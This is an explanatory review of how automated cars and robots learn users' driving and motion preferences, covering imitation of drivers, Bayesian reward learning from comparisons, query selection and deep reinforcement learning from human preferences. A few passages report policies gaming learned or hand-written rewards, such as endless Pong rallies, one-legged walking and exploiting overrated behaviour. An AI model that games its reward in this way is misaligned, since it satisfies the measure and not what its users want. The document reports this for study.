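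In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people adjust an automated car until they found its driving comfortable. The adjusted car drove more slowly and smoothly than the participants did themselves, stayed closer to the centre of the lane and left longer gaps. Not all of this reflects what people chose, because a computer can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings. The longer gaps are better evidence of preference, because participants could adjust the following distance.

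The best evidence for copying comes from a real motorway. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) recorded how 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove a route, then took them over it again in a cautious, mostly automated car. On a scale from −3 to 3, comfort averaged 2.26 for the 23 fairly cautious drivers whose style resembled the car's, and 1.83 for the 19 who drove more aggressively than the car. But nobody rode in an aggressive car, so we can't tell whether fast drivers want to be driven fast or just found this car too slow.

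Vasile and colleagues also asked participants to drive part of the route the way they would want an automated car to drive. On an aggressiveness scale from 0 to 1, these demonstrations averaged 0.36, not significantly different from the 0.38 average for the same people's normal driving. The participants may have wanted their own style, or, as Basu and colleagues had warned, people may be unable to demonstrate a style that they would enjoy but do not use themselves.

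These results show that not everyone wants a car that copies their driving, though some people may. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 drivers rated their own style and four typical styles extracted from recordings. Many liked their own style, though not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles. A well-chosen preset may therefore suit some drivers better than an exact copy of their own style.

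### Trust in automation

Some of the disagreement may come from how much people trust the machine. For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people about their driving habits, such as speed, following distance and lane changes, then asked how a self-driving car should behave in the same situations. Cautious answers scored 0, moderate ones 0.5, and aggressive ones, such as driving more than five miles per hour over the limit on a highway, scored 1. Respondents averaged 0.482 for their own driving and 0.381 for how they wanted the car to drive.

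Among people who trusted or somewhat trusted automation, the two scores did not differ significantly. Nojoumian concluded that "they would want a car that matched their personal driving behavior", as quoted in the university news article *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (Galoustian, 2021). People who were neutral or distrustful wanted a less aggressive car.

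The data don't fully support the conclusion about trusting people. The test compared the group's scores for driving with its scores for being driven, and these can look alike even if few individuals gave matching answers. The survey also relied on people's descriptions of their own driving, which Basu and colleagues found to be unreliable, and nobody took a ride. The survey does suggest that a preference can change as trust changes. If a nervous new passenger gets used to the car, a style close to their own driving may begin to suit them. Testing this would require following the same passengers over months.

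### A copy that takes instructions

Current systems still learn from how people drive, but they add ways to adjust the result. In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving.

One network turns the questionnaire into a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents the person's style, and another turns a stretch of driving into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more alike when they come from the same person and less alike when they don't. For a given stretch of driving, the network assigns each questionnaire a probability:

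P(questionnaire i) = exp(similarity i / τ) / Σ exp(similarity j / τ)

The sum runs over all drivers, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the network distinguishes between them. With three drivers, similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and τ = 0.5, the first questionnaire gets a probability of 69%. Training raises this probability if the first driver was driving.

The policy takes the embedding as an input and corrects the speed and steering proposed by SimLingo, an existing driving model. During this stage of training, its reward is higher the closer its actions are to the recorded driver's. After training, the embedding comes from the questionnaire alone, so the system predicts a new user's driving style from what they write about themselves, without a recording of their driving.

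Users can also give instructions in ordinary language, such as "I'm in a rush" or "I'm tired". For this, Wang and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

R = w(safety) × safety + w(efficiency) × efficiency + w(comfort) × comfort

Safety depends on keeping the time to collision above a minimum, efficiency on staying near a preferred speed, and comfort on keeping steering and acceleration within limits. A large language model proposes the weights on these three goals, the preferred speed and the limits for each combination of instruction and scenario, and experts review them. An aggressive instruction raises the preferred speed and the weight on efficiency. It also permits a shorter time to collision, so the instruction affects the safety margin as well as comfort.

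Wang and colleagues compared the full system with SimLingo and with a version whose three weights stayed fixed. Any collision ended the route.

| | Average speed (m/s), aggressive / conservative | Routes completed successfully, aggressive / conservative |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 7.66 / 7.21 | 65.8% / 65.6% |
| Fixed weights | 7.86 / 7.75 | 71.0% / 71.1% |
| Style-dependent weights | 7.72 / 6.18 | 67.4% / 71.6% |

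Instructions barely affected the car's speed when the weights were fixed, but when the weights depended on the driving style, the car drove 25% faster under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones. Under neutral instructions, it averaged 6.34 metres per second. Aggressive instructions raised that speed a lot, and conservative ones lowered it only slightly. The car also completed fewer routes under aggressive instructions.

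To test whether the drivers' styles were recognisable, the researchers clustered all the drivers by their recordings. They then let the system drive with each person's embedding and counted how often a classifier put the result in that person's cluster. It did so 92% of the time for two drivers from the training data and 83% of the time for two new drivers. With an earlier method that supplied the policy with weights for speed and comfort, the figure was between 25% and 58% for the same four people. Ten evaluators also compared the system's driving with each person's recordings and rated the similarity at 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

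The figures for new drivers are impressive, given that the system had only their questionnaire answers. But each cluster contains several people, so the classifier's results show that the car drove like the right group, not necessarily like the right individual. The evaluators judged how well the car imitated someone, and none of the 30 drivers reported whether they would rather ride in a car that drives like them or in one that drives more calmly.

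### Labelled styles instead of individual drivers

In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues label short recordings by driving style instead of copying individual drivers. Their dataset contains nearly 30,000 scenes from real roads in Singapore and the United States. Each scene has two provisional labels. One comes from rules about speed, acceleration and distance that vary with the type of road. For example, low speed and wide margins at an intersection count as conservative. The other comes from a vision-language model (a network that takes in video and text), which answers questions such as whether the car is merging assertively or yielding.

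If either label is aggressive, the scene counts as aggressive. It counts as conservative only if both labels are conservative, and all other scenes count as normal. People then check the borderline cases. This procedure labelled 14.6% of scenes aggressive, 5.5% conservative and 79.8% normal. Aggressive scenes outnumber conservative ones partly because of the rule for combining the labels, so these figures are poor evidence that aggressive driving is more common than conservative driving.

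The benchmark scores a policy on safety and on how well it matches the label. The standards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road are the same for every style, while those for time to collision, comfort and progress depend on the label. Hao and colleagues gave four existing driving models the style label as an extra input. Three improved, and the best of them, DiffusionDrive, rose from 79.33 to 84.10. Its average distance from the human driver's path also fell by 14%. The fourth model, which has no cameras or other view of the road, got worse.

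A further test makes it doubtful that much of this improvement comes from matching the style. When the researchers gave the improved DiffusionDrive the conservative label in every scene, regardless of how the human had driven, it still scored 83.90. With the correct labels it scored only 0.2 points higher, although adding labels had raised the score by almost 5. Training with labels evidently helped the model, perhaps because they accounted for differences between drivers in similar scenes, but a car that is always cautious scores almost as well as one that matches each driver. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not penalise driving that is too safe or too smooth.

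No passengers took part in this benchmark. A high score means that, judged by the label, the car drove as someone had driven in that scene. The person who took the gap aggressively might still have hated riding with a driver who did the same.

### Correcting the copy

If most people want a car that drives as they do but more calmly, the obvious approach is to copy their driving and then tone it down. Craig and Nojoumian describe an autopilot from 2015 that learned from four months of one man's daily trips. Its designers already assumed that he would want it to drive more conservatively than he did. Newer methods make this adjustment easy. Zheng and colleagues learn a separate list of numbers for each driving style and can scale or combine these lists without retraining the policy.

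It is hard to know how large the correction should be. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, the average gap between people's own driving and the driving they wanted from the car was 0.10. The gap was 0.13 for women and 0.06 for men, so a correction of 0.10 would, on average, be too small for women and too large for men. In Basu and colleagues' experiment, the gap also varied between tasks and was reversed in one.

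A passenger's reactions during a ride can help the car learn their preferences. In *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, a simulator study of partly automated driving, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) found that pressing the brakes, trust and the situation on the road were among the main factors correlated with the style people preferred. The car can also ask the passenger to compare two rides, which takes no driving skill. People who don't drive have no recordings to copy, and neither do most people who buy a drone or a household robot. Even those who can demonstrate a task may want it done differently, like the people in Hertel and colleagues' study who wanted smoother motion than they had demonstrated.

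## Learning what a user values from comparisons

A car can learn from a passenger's comparisons without relying on the passenger's own driving or asking for scores. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 as an example of a task people find hard. They have to decide what a 7 means and then apply the same standard to the next manoeuvre.

The usual method models a user's preferences as a weighted sum of features that engineers have chosen in advance, and infers the weights from that user's answers. With five features, it estimates five weights.

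### Updating a belief about the weights

The software keeps a probability for every possible set of weights. Together these probabilities are its belief about the user: the prior before the user has answered anything, and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(weights | answers) ∝ P(weights) × P(answer 1 | weights) × P(answer 2 | weights) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each answer. The software multiplies the terms for each set of weights and rescales the results so they add to 1. This shifts probability toward weights that made the user's answers likely.

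Suppose again that a new passenger is equally likely to be rider 1 or rider 2, and this time says "wait". Rider 2 gives that answer 57% of the time and rider 1 40%, so the probability that the passenger has rider 2's weights rises from 50% to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.40) = 59%. If the passenger says "wait" five times in a row, the probability reaches 86%.

A real rider 2 would have only a 6% chance of answering "wait" five times in a row. In 30 answers, rider 2 would typically say "wait" 17 times and "merge" 13 times, and the belief would then be about 85%. At this noise level, the software needs about 30 typical answers to reach the belief it would have reached after five straight "wait" answers.

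With a better query, the car needs far fewer answers to learn a rider's weights. Suppose each recording covers a longer drive with five merges, so that the differences in speed and discomfort are five times larger. Rider 2 then says "wait" 80% of the time and rider 1 says it 11% of the time. A single "wait" raises the probability that the rider has rider 2's weights from 50% to 88%, slightly more than five "wait" answers about single merges would.

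Larger differences between two rides help only if riders with different weights would choose differently. If one ride is faster and just as comfortable, a rider who cares most about speed and one who cares most about comfort will probably both choose it, so the choice is little help in working out which of them is in the car. A useful query also has to be easy for each rider to answer.

### Choosing the next query

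Real users do not come in two types, so the software has to consider every combination of weights. Sadigh and colleagues start by treating all combinations as equally likely, up to a maximum overall size, and then choose each query in light of the answers so far. Researchers call this active query selection. Sadigh and colleagues' version, volume removal, works as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of weights from the current belief.
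2. Take a candidate pair of trajectories and calculate, for each sampled set of weights, the probability of each answer.
3. For each answer, average 1 − P(answer | weights) over the sample. Bayes' rule multiplies every probability by a number below 1, and this average is the share of the total that the answer would remove before rescaling.
4. Score the pair by the smaller of the two averages, because the user might give either answer.
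5. Search for the pair with the highest score, show it to the user, update the belief and begin again.

In the last step, the software designs the query from scratch. It adjusts the cars' starting positions, the other car's movements, and the steering and acceleration in both trajectories.

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated car with five features: distance from the road's edge, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A program with hidden weights answered the queries without error, and after 200 queries the learned weights were close to the hidden ones. The method did significantly better than one that chose driving scenes at random, and better than one that picked the best query from a ready-made set. The advantage over the ready-made set disappeared when the algorithms could choose any combination of feature differences, even one that no pair of possible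 drives could produce. Designing queries from scratch seems to help mainly because a fixed set of examples can't easily cover realistic driving.

Volume removal can give its highest score to a query that reveals nothing. In the example of the two riders, the averages for the two answers always add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5, and a query reaches it whenever the software assigns both answers the same probability. A pair of identical trajectories therefore gets the highest score, as *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out. Volume removal also tends to produce pairs that are nearly equally good, which users find hard to judge.

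The remedy in *Asking Easy Questions* is to choose the query with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The gain is large when the software cannot predict the answer but the user, whatever their weights, would be sure of it. For a passenger who is equally likely to be either rider, the two measures rank three possible queries in opposite orders:

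| Query | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical rides | 0.500 | 0 |
| One merge or one wait | 0.483 | 0.02 |
| Five merges or five waits | 0.456 | 0.39 |

Volume removal still worked in Sadigh's simulations because the search rarely finds the best-scoring query. It usually stops at a pair that scores better than its close neighbours, which can still be informative. In later simulations with cars and robots, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal and fewer wrong answers from simulated users, especially early on. Allowing the answer "about equal" helped volume removal a great deal, but information gain still performed better.

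The timing of a query also matters. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the car asks the user during the drive, when it reaches a decision that depends on their taste, such as whether to slow down behind another car or overtake it. In simulation, this method needed fewer queries on average than two alternatives and led to better driving.

### Asking in batches

Computing a good query takes time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), volume removal took an average of 79.2 seconds to generate each query in a driving simulator. At that rate, someone answering 20 queries would wait about 26 minutes for the computer.

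Bıyık and Sadigh instead generate ten queries at once and update the belief after the user answers all ten. However, the ten highest-scoring queries are often nearly identical. The method that worked best overall, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring candidates from a pool of 500,000. It finds the two most similar queries, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain. The average time fell to 5.5 seconds per query, or less than two minutes for 20.

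The drawback of choosing queries in batches is that no query can benefit from the other answers in its batch. In a simple test system, choosing queries one at a time needed the fewest answers, successive elimination came next, and taking the top ten queries without removing near-duplicates was the worst of the batch methods. In two of the other simulations, a lunar lander and a robot that tosses a ball, choosing one at a time did poorly, probably because its search got stuck on bad queries.

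Some of the time saved comes from the pool, which Bıyık and Sadigh prepared in advance only for the batch methods. They argue that the one-at-a-time method would be slow even with a pool, because it must draw a new sample of weights after every answer. A later version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), selects batches with a probability distribution that favours dissimilar queries.

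### What people's answers revealed

Sadigh also tried volume removal with people. Each participant answered ten queries, and the software updated the same starting belief to fit their answers. Participants then rated driving based on their learned weights and on slightly and heavily altered versions of them. They tended to prefer the learned weights, but most participants' weights were very similar, which Sadigh attributes to the limitations of the features and the simulator. The shared starting belief may also have contributed, since ten answers can shift it only so far.

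Bıyık and Sadigh's study makes the shared starting point a less likely explanation. Ten people answered 150 driving queries each, and eight of them still ended up with similar weights for staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Of the remaining two, one preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The software was also less certain about these two users' weights. Their answers may reflect how people read a simple two-dimensional simulator more than how they would want a real car to behave.

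The same ten people also taught the simulated robot to toss a ball, and in this task their preferences differed clearly. Some wanted the ball in the green basket and others in the red one. Some of those who preferred green wanted the robot to throw the ball far away rather than into the red basket, because a long throw was at least an attempt at the green one. The method can therefore detect different preferences when the task and the features allow people to express them.

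About 70 answers were enough for the software to drive sensibly in one scene where the speed was fixed and it only had to steer. The tossing task took about 100. That is a lot of questions for a passenger to answer, and in the driving task most of the effort went into learning what nearly everyone wants.

### Asking for the reason

Users can give more information per query by explaining their choice. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu and colleagues ask which of two trajectories the user prefers and then which feature mattered most. Their model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

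P(feature f) ∝ exp(β × |weight of f × difference in f|)

Here β is another rationality coefficient, which is higher for people who identify the right feature more reliably.

For rider 1 in the merging example, speed contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and discomfort contributes 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. For rider 2, speed contributes 0.21 and discomfort contributes 0.49. With β = 1, rider 1 names discomfort as the reason 40% of the time and rider 2 names it 57% of the time. If the passenger says "wait, because of the discomfort", the probability that the passenger has rider 2's weights rises to 67%, compared with 59% for "wait" alone.

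The model simplifies by treating the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are known. For example, waiting is slower than merging, so a passenger who likes speed cannot sensibly choose to wait and give speed as the reason, but the model allows that combination.

Basu and colleagues tested the method with ten students, who answered 20 comparisons without giving a reason and 20 with a reason. In ten new driving scenes, the students chose the car trained on answers with reasons over the car trained on answers without them 74% of the time. They had answered two questions per query for the first car and only one for the second, so the result does not show that reasons are more useful than the same number of extra comparisons. Most of the students found the additional question useful.

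Asking for reasons may also make users' comparisons more reliable. In a pilot, the rationality coefficient for comparisons was 5.65 when users also named a feature and 1.6 when they did not. Some of this difference probably arose because the software chose pairs that differed in only a few features when it was going to ask for a reason.

Letting users skip giving a reason when they were unsure improved learning in simulation. In one example with 40 queries, it raised the final probability on weights close to the true ones from about 0.6 to 0.8. But when Basu and colleagues included the option to skip in the model that selects queries, that probability fell to 0.23. They had expected a more accurate model of the user to help, and suspect that it interacts badly with volume removal.

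### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration contains much more information than one comparison, even if it is clumsy. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, use it to form the prior, so that the first query already concerns plausible weights:

P(weights | demonstration) ∝ exp(β × R(demonstration))

Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely, and β sets how strongly the demonstration shifts the belief about the weights. Comparisons then refine that belief.

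In a driving simulation, one demonstration and ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone. In a simulated reaching task for a robot arm, the same combination worked as well as 20 comparisons alone. Demonstrations were harder to produce for the robot arm and therefore worse, and three worked less well than one.

These savings may be smaller for real passengers, because the simulated demonstrations came from a program that was trying to maximise the true reward. As the experiments on copying found, people often want to be driven more calmly than they drive themselves. If a passenger who drives like rider 1 but wants to be driven like rider 2 gives a demonstration that puts 80% of the belief on rider 1's weights, the passenger would have to answer "wait" four times in a row to bring the belief in the two riders back to roughly even. A low β limits the harm from a misleading demonstration,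 but it also reduces the benefit of a good one.

Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person tried two methods, one using five demonstrations and the other using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more of them preferred the robot trained with comparisons, and they would also rather use that method again. Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the block so strongly that they did not try to reach a goal near it.

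The experiment shows the value of adding comparisons to demonstrations, but not the value of adding demonstrations to comparisons, because no group used comparisons alone. It also casts some doubt on the claim that comparing is easier, since participants did not rate the method with comparisons as significantly easier to use. Several complained of waiting about 45 seconds for each query, and one found the queries hard to understand.

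### Rewards that are not a weighted sum

A passenger who likes a two-second gap to the car ahead may dislike both a one-second and a four-second gap. A single weight on gap size cannot represent this preference, because it always gives higher scores either to larger gaps or to smaller ones. Engineers could add a feature that measures how far the gap is from two seconds, but they would already have to know this passenger's ideal gap.

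*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. In its basic form, the correlation between the rewards of two trajectories is exp(−θ × d²), where d is the distance between their features and θ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With θ = 1, the correlation is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. An answer about a two-second gap therefore affects the estimate for a slightly longer gap but hardly changes it for a very long one. This lets the software learn a reward curve that rises and then falls. It chooses queries by information gain.

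Ten people taught a robot arm to play a form of mini-golf with this method. Each person gave eight targets different scores, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the area the robot can reach, so it cannot favour a target in the middle. After 15 queries per method, the results were:

| Method | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
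|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |

The ratings are more convincing than the predictions, which were tested on only five queries per person. The task was also hard for weighted sums, because the robot could set speed and angle separately. In a car, higher speed usually brings more discomfort, and if discomfort rises faster than speed, a weighted sum can give a moderate speed the highest score. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the Gaussian process eventually predicted answers about as well as a weighted sum but learned more slowly. It also needs a lot of computation when there are many features, so engineers still have to choose a few good ones.

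### Preferences that change with the situation

The same passenger may be patient on an empty road and impatient after another car has cut in. If that passenger answers like rider 1 half the time and like rider 2 the other half, a method with one set of weights will treat the changes as noise. It will conclude that the passenger is nearly indifferent, as it would if it pooled the answers of two different people.

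Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, give each user two sets of weights, one for each mood, and also learn what makes the user switch. The probability of entering a mood depends on the features of what the user has just experienced:

P(mood j next) ∝ exp(bⱼ · features of the last clip)

The numbers in bⱼ describe how strongly each feature pushes the user towards mood j. A single comparison cannot reveal a switch between moods, so each query has three parts. The user watches a clip, such as one of a car cutting in, chooses one of two continuations, and then chooses between two ways for that continuation to proceed. If someone gives way at first but blocks the other car in the last part, the experience in between may have changed what they want.

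The method recovered both sets of weights from simulated users who switched between them, including users who answered noisily. It found little switching in ten real people. The average rewards under each person's two sets of weights differed by only 6% to 12%, and ratings of the resulting drives did not depend noticeably on mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that the simulator was not realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated. They also note that the method used most of its queries to learn to drive legally, leaving few for finding differences between moods. The study therefore does not settle whether passengers' preferences change during a ride, and a car that assumes they do would need many more answers from each user.

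### Features the engineers left out

Bayes' rule finds the best weights for the features it is given, even if the user cares about something else. Suppose a passenger dislikes driving beside lorries and chooses the faster ride whenever it passes a lorry sooner. If the only features are speed and discomfort, the software will infer that this passenger likes speed. More answers of the same kind will strengthen that inference, and the car will then drive too fast on roads with no lorries. One way to catch such omissions is to learn an extra feature from the user's answers, as Katz and colleagues did.

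Sadigh's dissertation gives a way to measure how wrong a learned reward is. If the reward scores trajectory A above B by some margin but the person prefers B, the difference between the two scores must be off by at least that margin. From 100 comparisons, Sadigh estimated how large such errors tend to be and chose 0.1 as a reasonable limit on the error in a trajectory's score. In simulation, an automated car used a learned reward to predict another driver's actions. Its lane change stayed safe until the error reached 0.11, but crossing an intersection could end in a collision at an error of 0.025.

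This method treats every surprising answer as a fault in the reward, although some will be mistakes by the user. Telling the two apart requires asking the same question again, because users will often correct a mistake the second time but should repeat their answer if it reflects a preference for something the features leave out.

### Errors that do not follow the formula

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward, so two rides that differ in one obvious way should be as easy to compare as two that differ in six, if the difference in reward is the same. The pilot by Basu and colleagues casts some doubt on this. The estimated coefficient more than tripled when the software chose pairs that differed in fewer features and asked for a reason.

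A wrong coefficient makes the software's estimates too confident or too cautious. Multiplying the coefficient by five has the same effect in the formula as making the feature differences five times larger. If the software treats a passenger as five times as consistent as they are, one "wait" about a single merge will raise the probability it assigns to rider 2's weights to 88%, when the evidence justifies only 59%. A few careless early answers could then move its estimate toward the wrong weights.

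This problem tends not to show up in simulations because simulated users either make no mistakes or make them exactly as the formula predicts. A method will therefore probably need more queries with real people than it does in simulation.

### Risks that people do not weigh linearly

Most comparisons show two definite outcomes, but a real manoeuvre can turn out in several ways. Researchers usually assume that people value an uncertain action by its expected utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. But behavioural economists have long found that people give too much weight to rare disasters and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

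Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, compare expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that allows for both tendencies. It replaces a probability p with a weight:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

When the exponent γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is 0.69, one of the values in the study, a 1% chance counts as almost 6%. In one of the two profiles of risk-sensitive users, a loss also counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

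Suppose a merge has a 1% chance of ending in an emergency stop, and a passenger avoids it because the risk feels more like 6%. Software that assumes people maximize expected utility can account for this choice only by overestimating how much the passenger dislikes emergency stops, by a factor of almost six. The car would then try too hard to avoid hard braking when the braking is certain and the alternative is worse.

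Tung and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. They ran each possible action 50 times to find the range of outcomes, and recorded the robot's progress and smoothness, its distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to move out of its way, and any collisions. For risk-sensitive users, the learner based on prospect theory chose clearly better actions in new scenes. For users who followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better, because the prospect theory learner had to estimate extra numbers for no benefit.

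All the users in this study were simulated. Each learner did best when the answers came from the same formula that was built into it, so a mismatch can hurt performance. The study doesn't show which formula fits people who live or work around robots. Testing that would require queries that show people the range of possible outcomes, because two clips in which nothing goes wrong give them little reason to think about risk.

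## Training a whole policy from comparisons

A system that learns only weights for a few chosen features cannot discover that a passenger dislikes driving beside lorries unless one of those features records when the car is beside one. A neural network avoids this limit by taking in the whole state, which for a car might include the position, speed and type of every nearby vehicle. The network gives each moment a reward, and it has to learn from the passenger's comparisons which parts of the state matter.

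This flexibility makes learning harder. Even a small network has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so software can't keep a probability for every combination, as it can with five weights. Training instead searches for one set of values that fits the answers. This usually takes hundreds or thousands of answers, and many different sets of values may fit them equally well.

### From labelled clips to a policy

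The usual loop of queries, reward updates and policy training now runs in a simulator. The software cuts recordings of the policy's behaviour into clips, often one or two seconds long. A person picks the better of two clips or calls them equally good, and the software discards any pair the person can't judge. Training adjusts the reward network to predict the remaining answers, called labels, and reinforcement learning then uses the network's output as the reward. After each update of the network, the software either recalculates the rewards for old experience or discards it.

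A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its moments, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the totals for two clips into a predicted probability for each answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln P(the clip the person chose)

Suppose the network assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.6 to the three moments of clip A, and 0.2 to each of the three moments of clip B. The totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the network predicts a 45% chance that the person will choose A. If they do, the loss is 0.80. It would have been 0.11 if the network had given A a 90% chance and 2.30 if it had given A 10%, so surprising answers change the network most.

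This answer raises the rewards for all three moments of A, including the third, even if the person chose A despite it. The network can correct this only if similar moments appear in clips that the person rejects. Shorter clips narrow down which moment mattered, but they are harder to judge. A two-second clip can show sudden braking but not a whole merge.

### How the method developed

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were the first to make learning from comparisons work with large neural networks. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to compare pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human labels produced policies nearly as good as those trained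 on the true reward. On Atari games, 5,500 labels gave more mixed results.

The same method can also teach different styles in the same game. In Enduro, a racing game where players try to pass other cars, about 1,300 answers taught a policy to stay level with them much of the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. The researchers gave the answers in both cases, so neither shows how well an ordinary user could teach a style.

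Christiano and colleagues also tested making all the queries at the start of training. In the game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless, repetitive rallies. The reward network had learned only part of the task from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, reduced the number of labels with two changes. Before asking anything, their policy explores by itself. It earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

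exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest earlier state)

The first queries then show varied movements, which are easier to judge than random twitching. This kind of exploration is harmless in a simulator but would be unacceptable in a car with a passenger.

The other change Lee and colleagues make is to keep old experience and recalculate all its rewards whenever the network changes. Reusing old experience makes reinforcement learning more efficient, but the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the network. If an early version gave a hard swerve 0.8 and the current one gives it −0.3, a policy that learns from the stored value will keep swerving. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience.

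This method matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks, using 1,400 synthetic labels (comparisons made by a program in place of a human). The paper's version of the earlier method fell short of its own equivalent target, even with up to 2,100 labels in some tests. A simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 human answers. Another simulated robot had earned the maximum hand-written score by walking on only one of its two legs, and it learned to use both from 200 human answers. The human judges were again the researchers, who knew how their answers would be used.

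### Several reward networks instead of one

Both methods train a small group of reward networks, called an ensemble, instead of one. Christiano and colleagues use three and train each on a different random sample of the answers. The networks' reward estimates tend to be similar for behaviour that the user has often judged and to differ for behaviour that few answers cover.

This disagreement helps the software choose queries. Suppose three networks each give clip A a 50% chance of beating clip B. All three rate the clips about equally good, so another answer would reveal little. For another pair, their predictions are 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is also 50%, but an answer would help show which network is closer to the truth. If the three networks are equally likely to be right, the information gain is 0 bits for the first pair and 0.35 bits for the second.

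Christiano and colleagues therefore drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed the person those on which the networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, however, random queries worked better. Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk, but made no difference in simpler tasks.

Pairs that the software is uncertain about can also be poor questions for a person. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENIOR* that the software may choose a clip in which a robot arm barely moves. Their method favours pairs in which the arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions. With synthetic labels, it averaged 97% success on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. On a real arm, the trained policies opened a door in 85% of attempts and closed a box in 60%, compared with 50% and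 10% for PEBBLE.

However, Ni and colleagues did not test whether people find these queries easier, because their labels came from a program that can compare any two clips. Making 10% of the labels wrong sharply reduced their method's success in both tasks they tried. Christiano and colleagues protect against such mistakes by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability of either answer is then never below 5%, so one careless click can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

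An ensemble also limits the effect of one network overrating a behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that a network overrates by accident. If one network gives a strange manoeuvre a reward of 3 and two others give it 0, the average is only 1, so training is less likely to favour it. Averaging does not help when all the networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they are trained on largely the same answers.

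### A drone that learned acrobatics from comparisons

Merk and colleagues, at the University of Zurich, took these methods from simulated robots to a real drone. Their main task was the powerloop, in which a quadcopter repeatedly flies a full vertical circle. The hand-written reward for this task was roughly

R = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands

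They used it to train one policy directly and to produce synthetic labels for others.

Their method, which they call REC, uses five reward networks. It treats the reward at each moment as uncertain, with a mean and a spread taken from the five predictions, and replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean A − mean B) / √(spread A² + spread B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose clip A's mean reward is higher than clip B's by 1. If both clips have a spread of 0.5, A has a 92% chance of being preferred under the formula. If both have a spread of 2, because the networks disagree more, the chance falls to 64%.

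The spread represents the networks' uncertainty about the reward, not the user's inconsistency. If all five networks agreed exactly, the formula would predict every answer with certainty, however careless the user was. The loss therefore includes a term that keeps the average spread near 0.05.

The method also treats errors at different moments as independent, which probably makes it overconfident. For a clip of 60 moments, each with a spread of 0.05, the formula gives a total spread of 0.39. If each network instead overrated or underrated every moment in the clip by a constant amount, the total spread would be 3.0.

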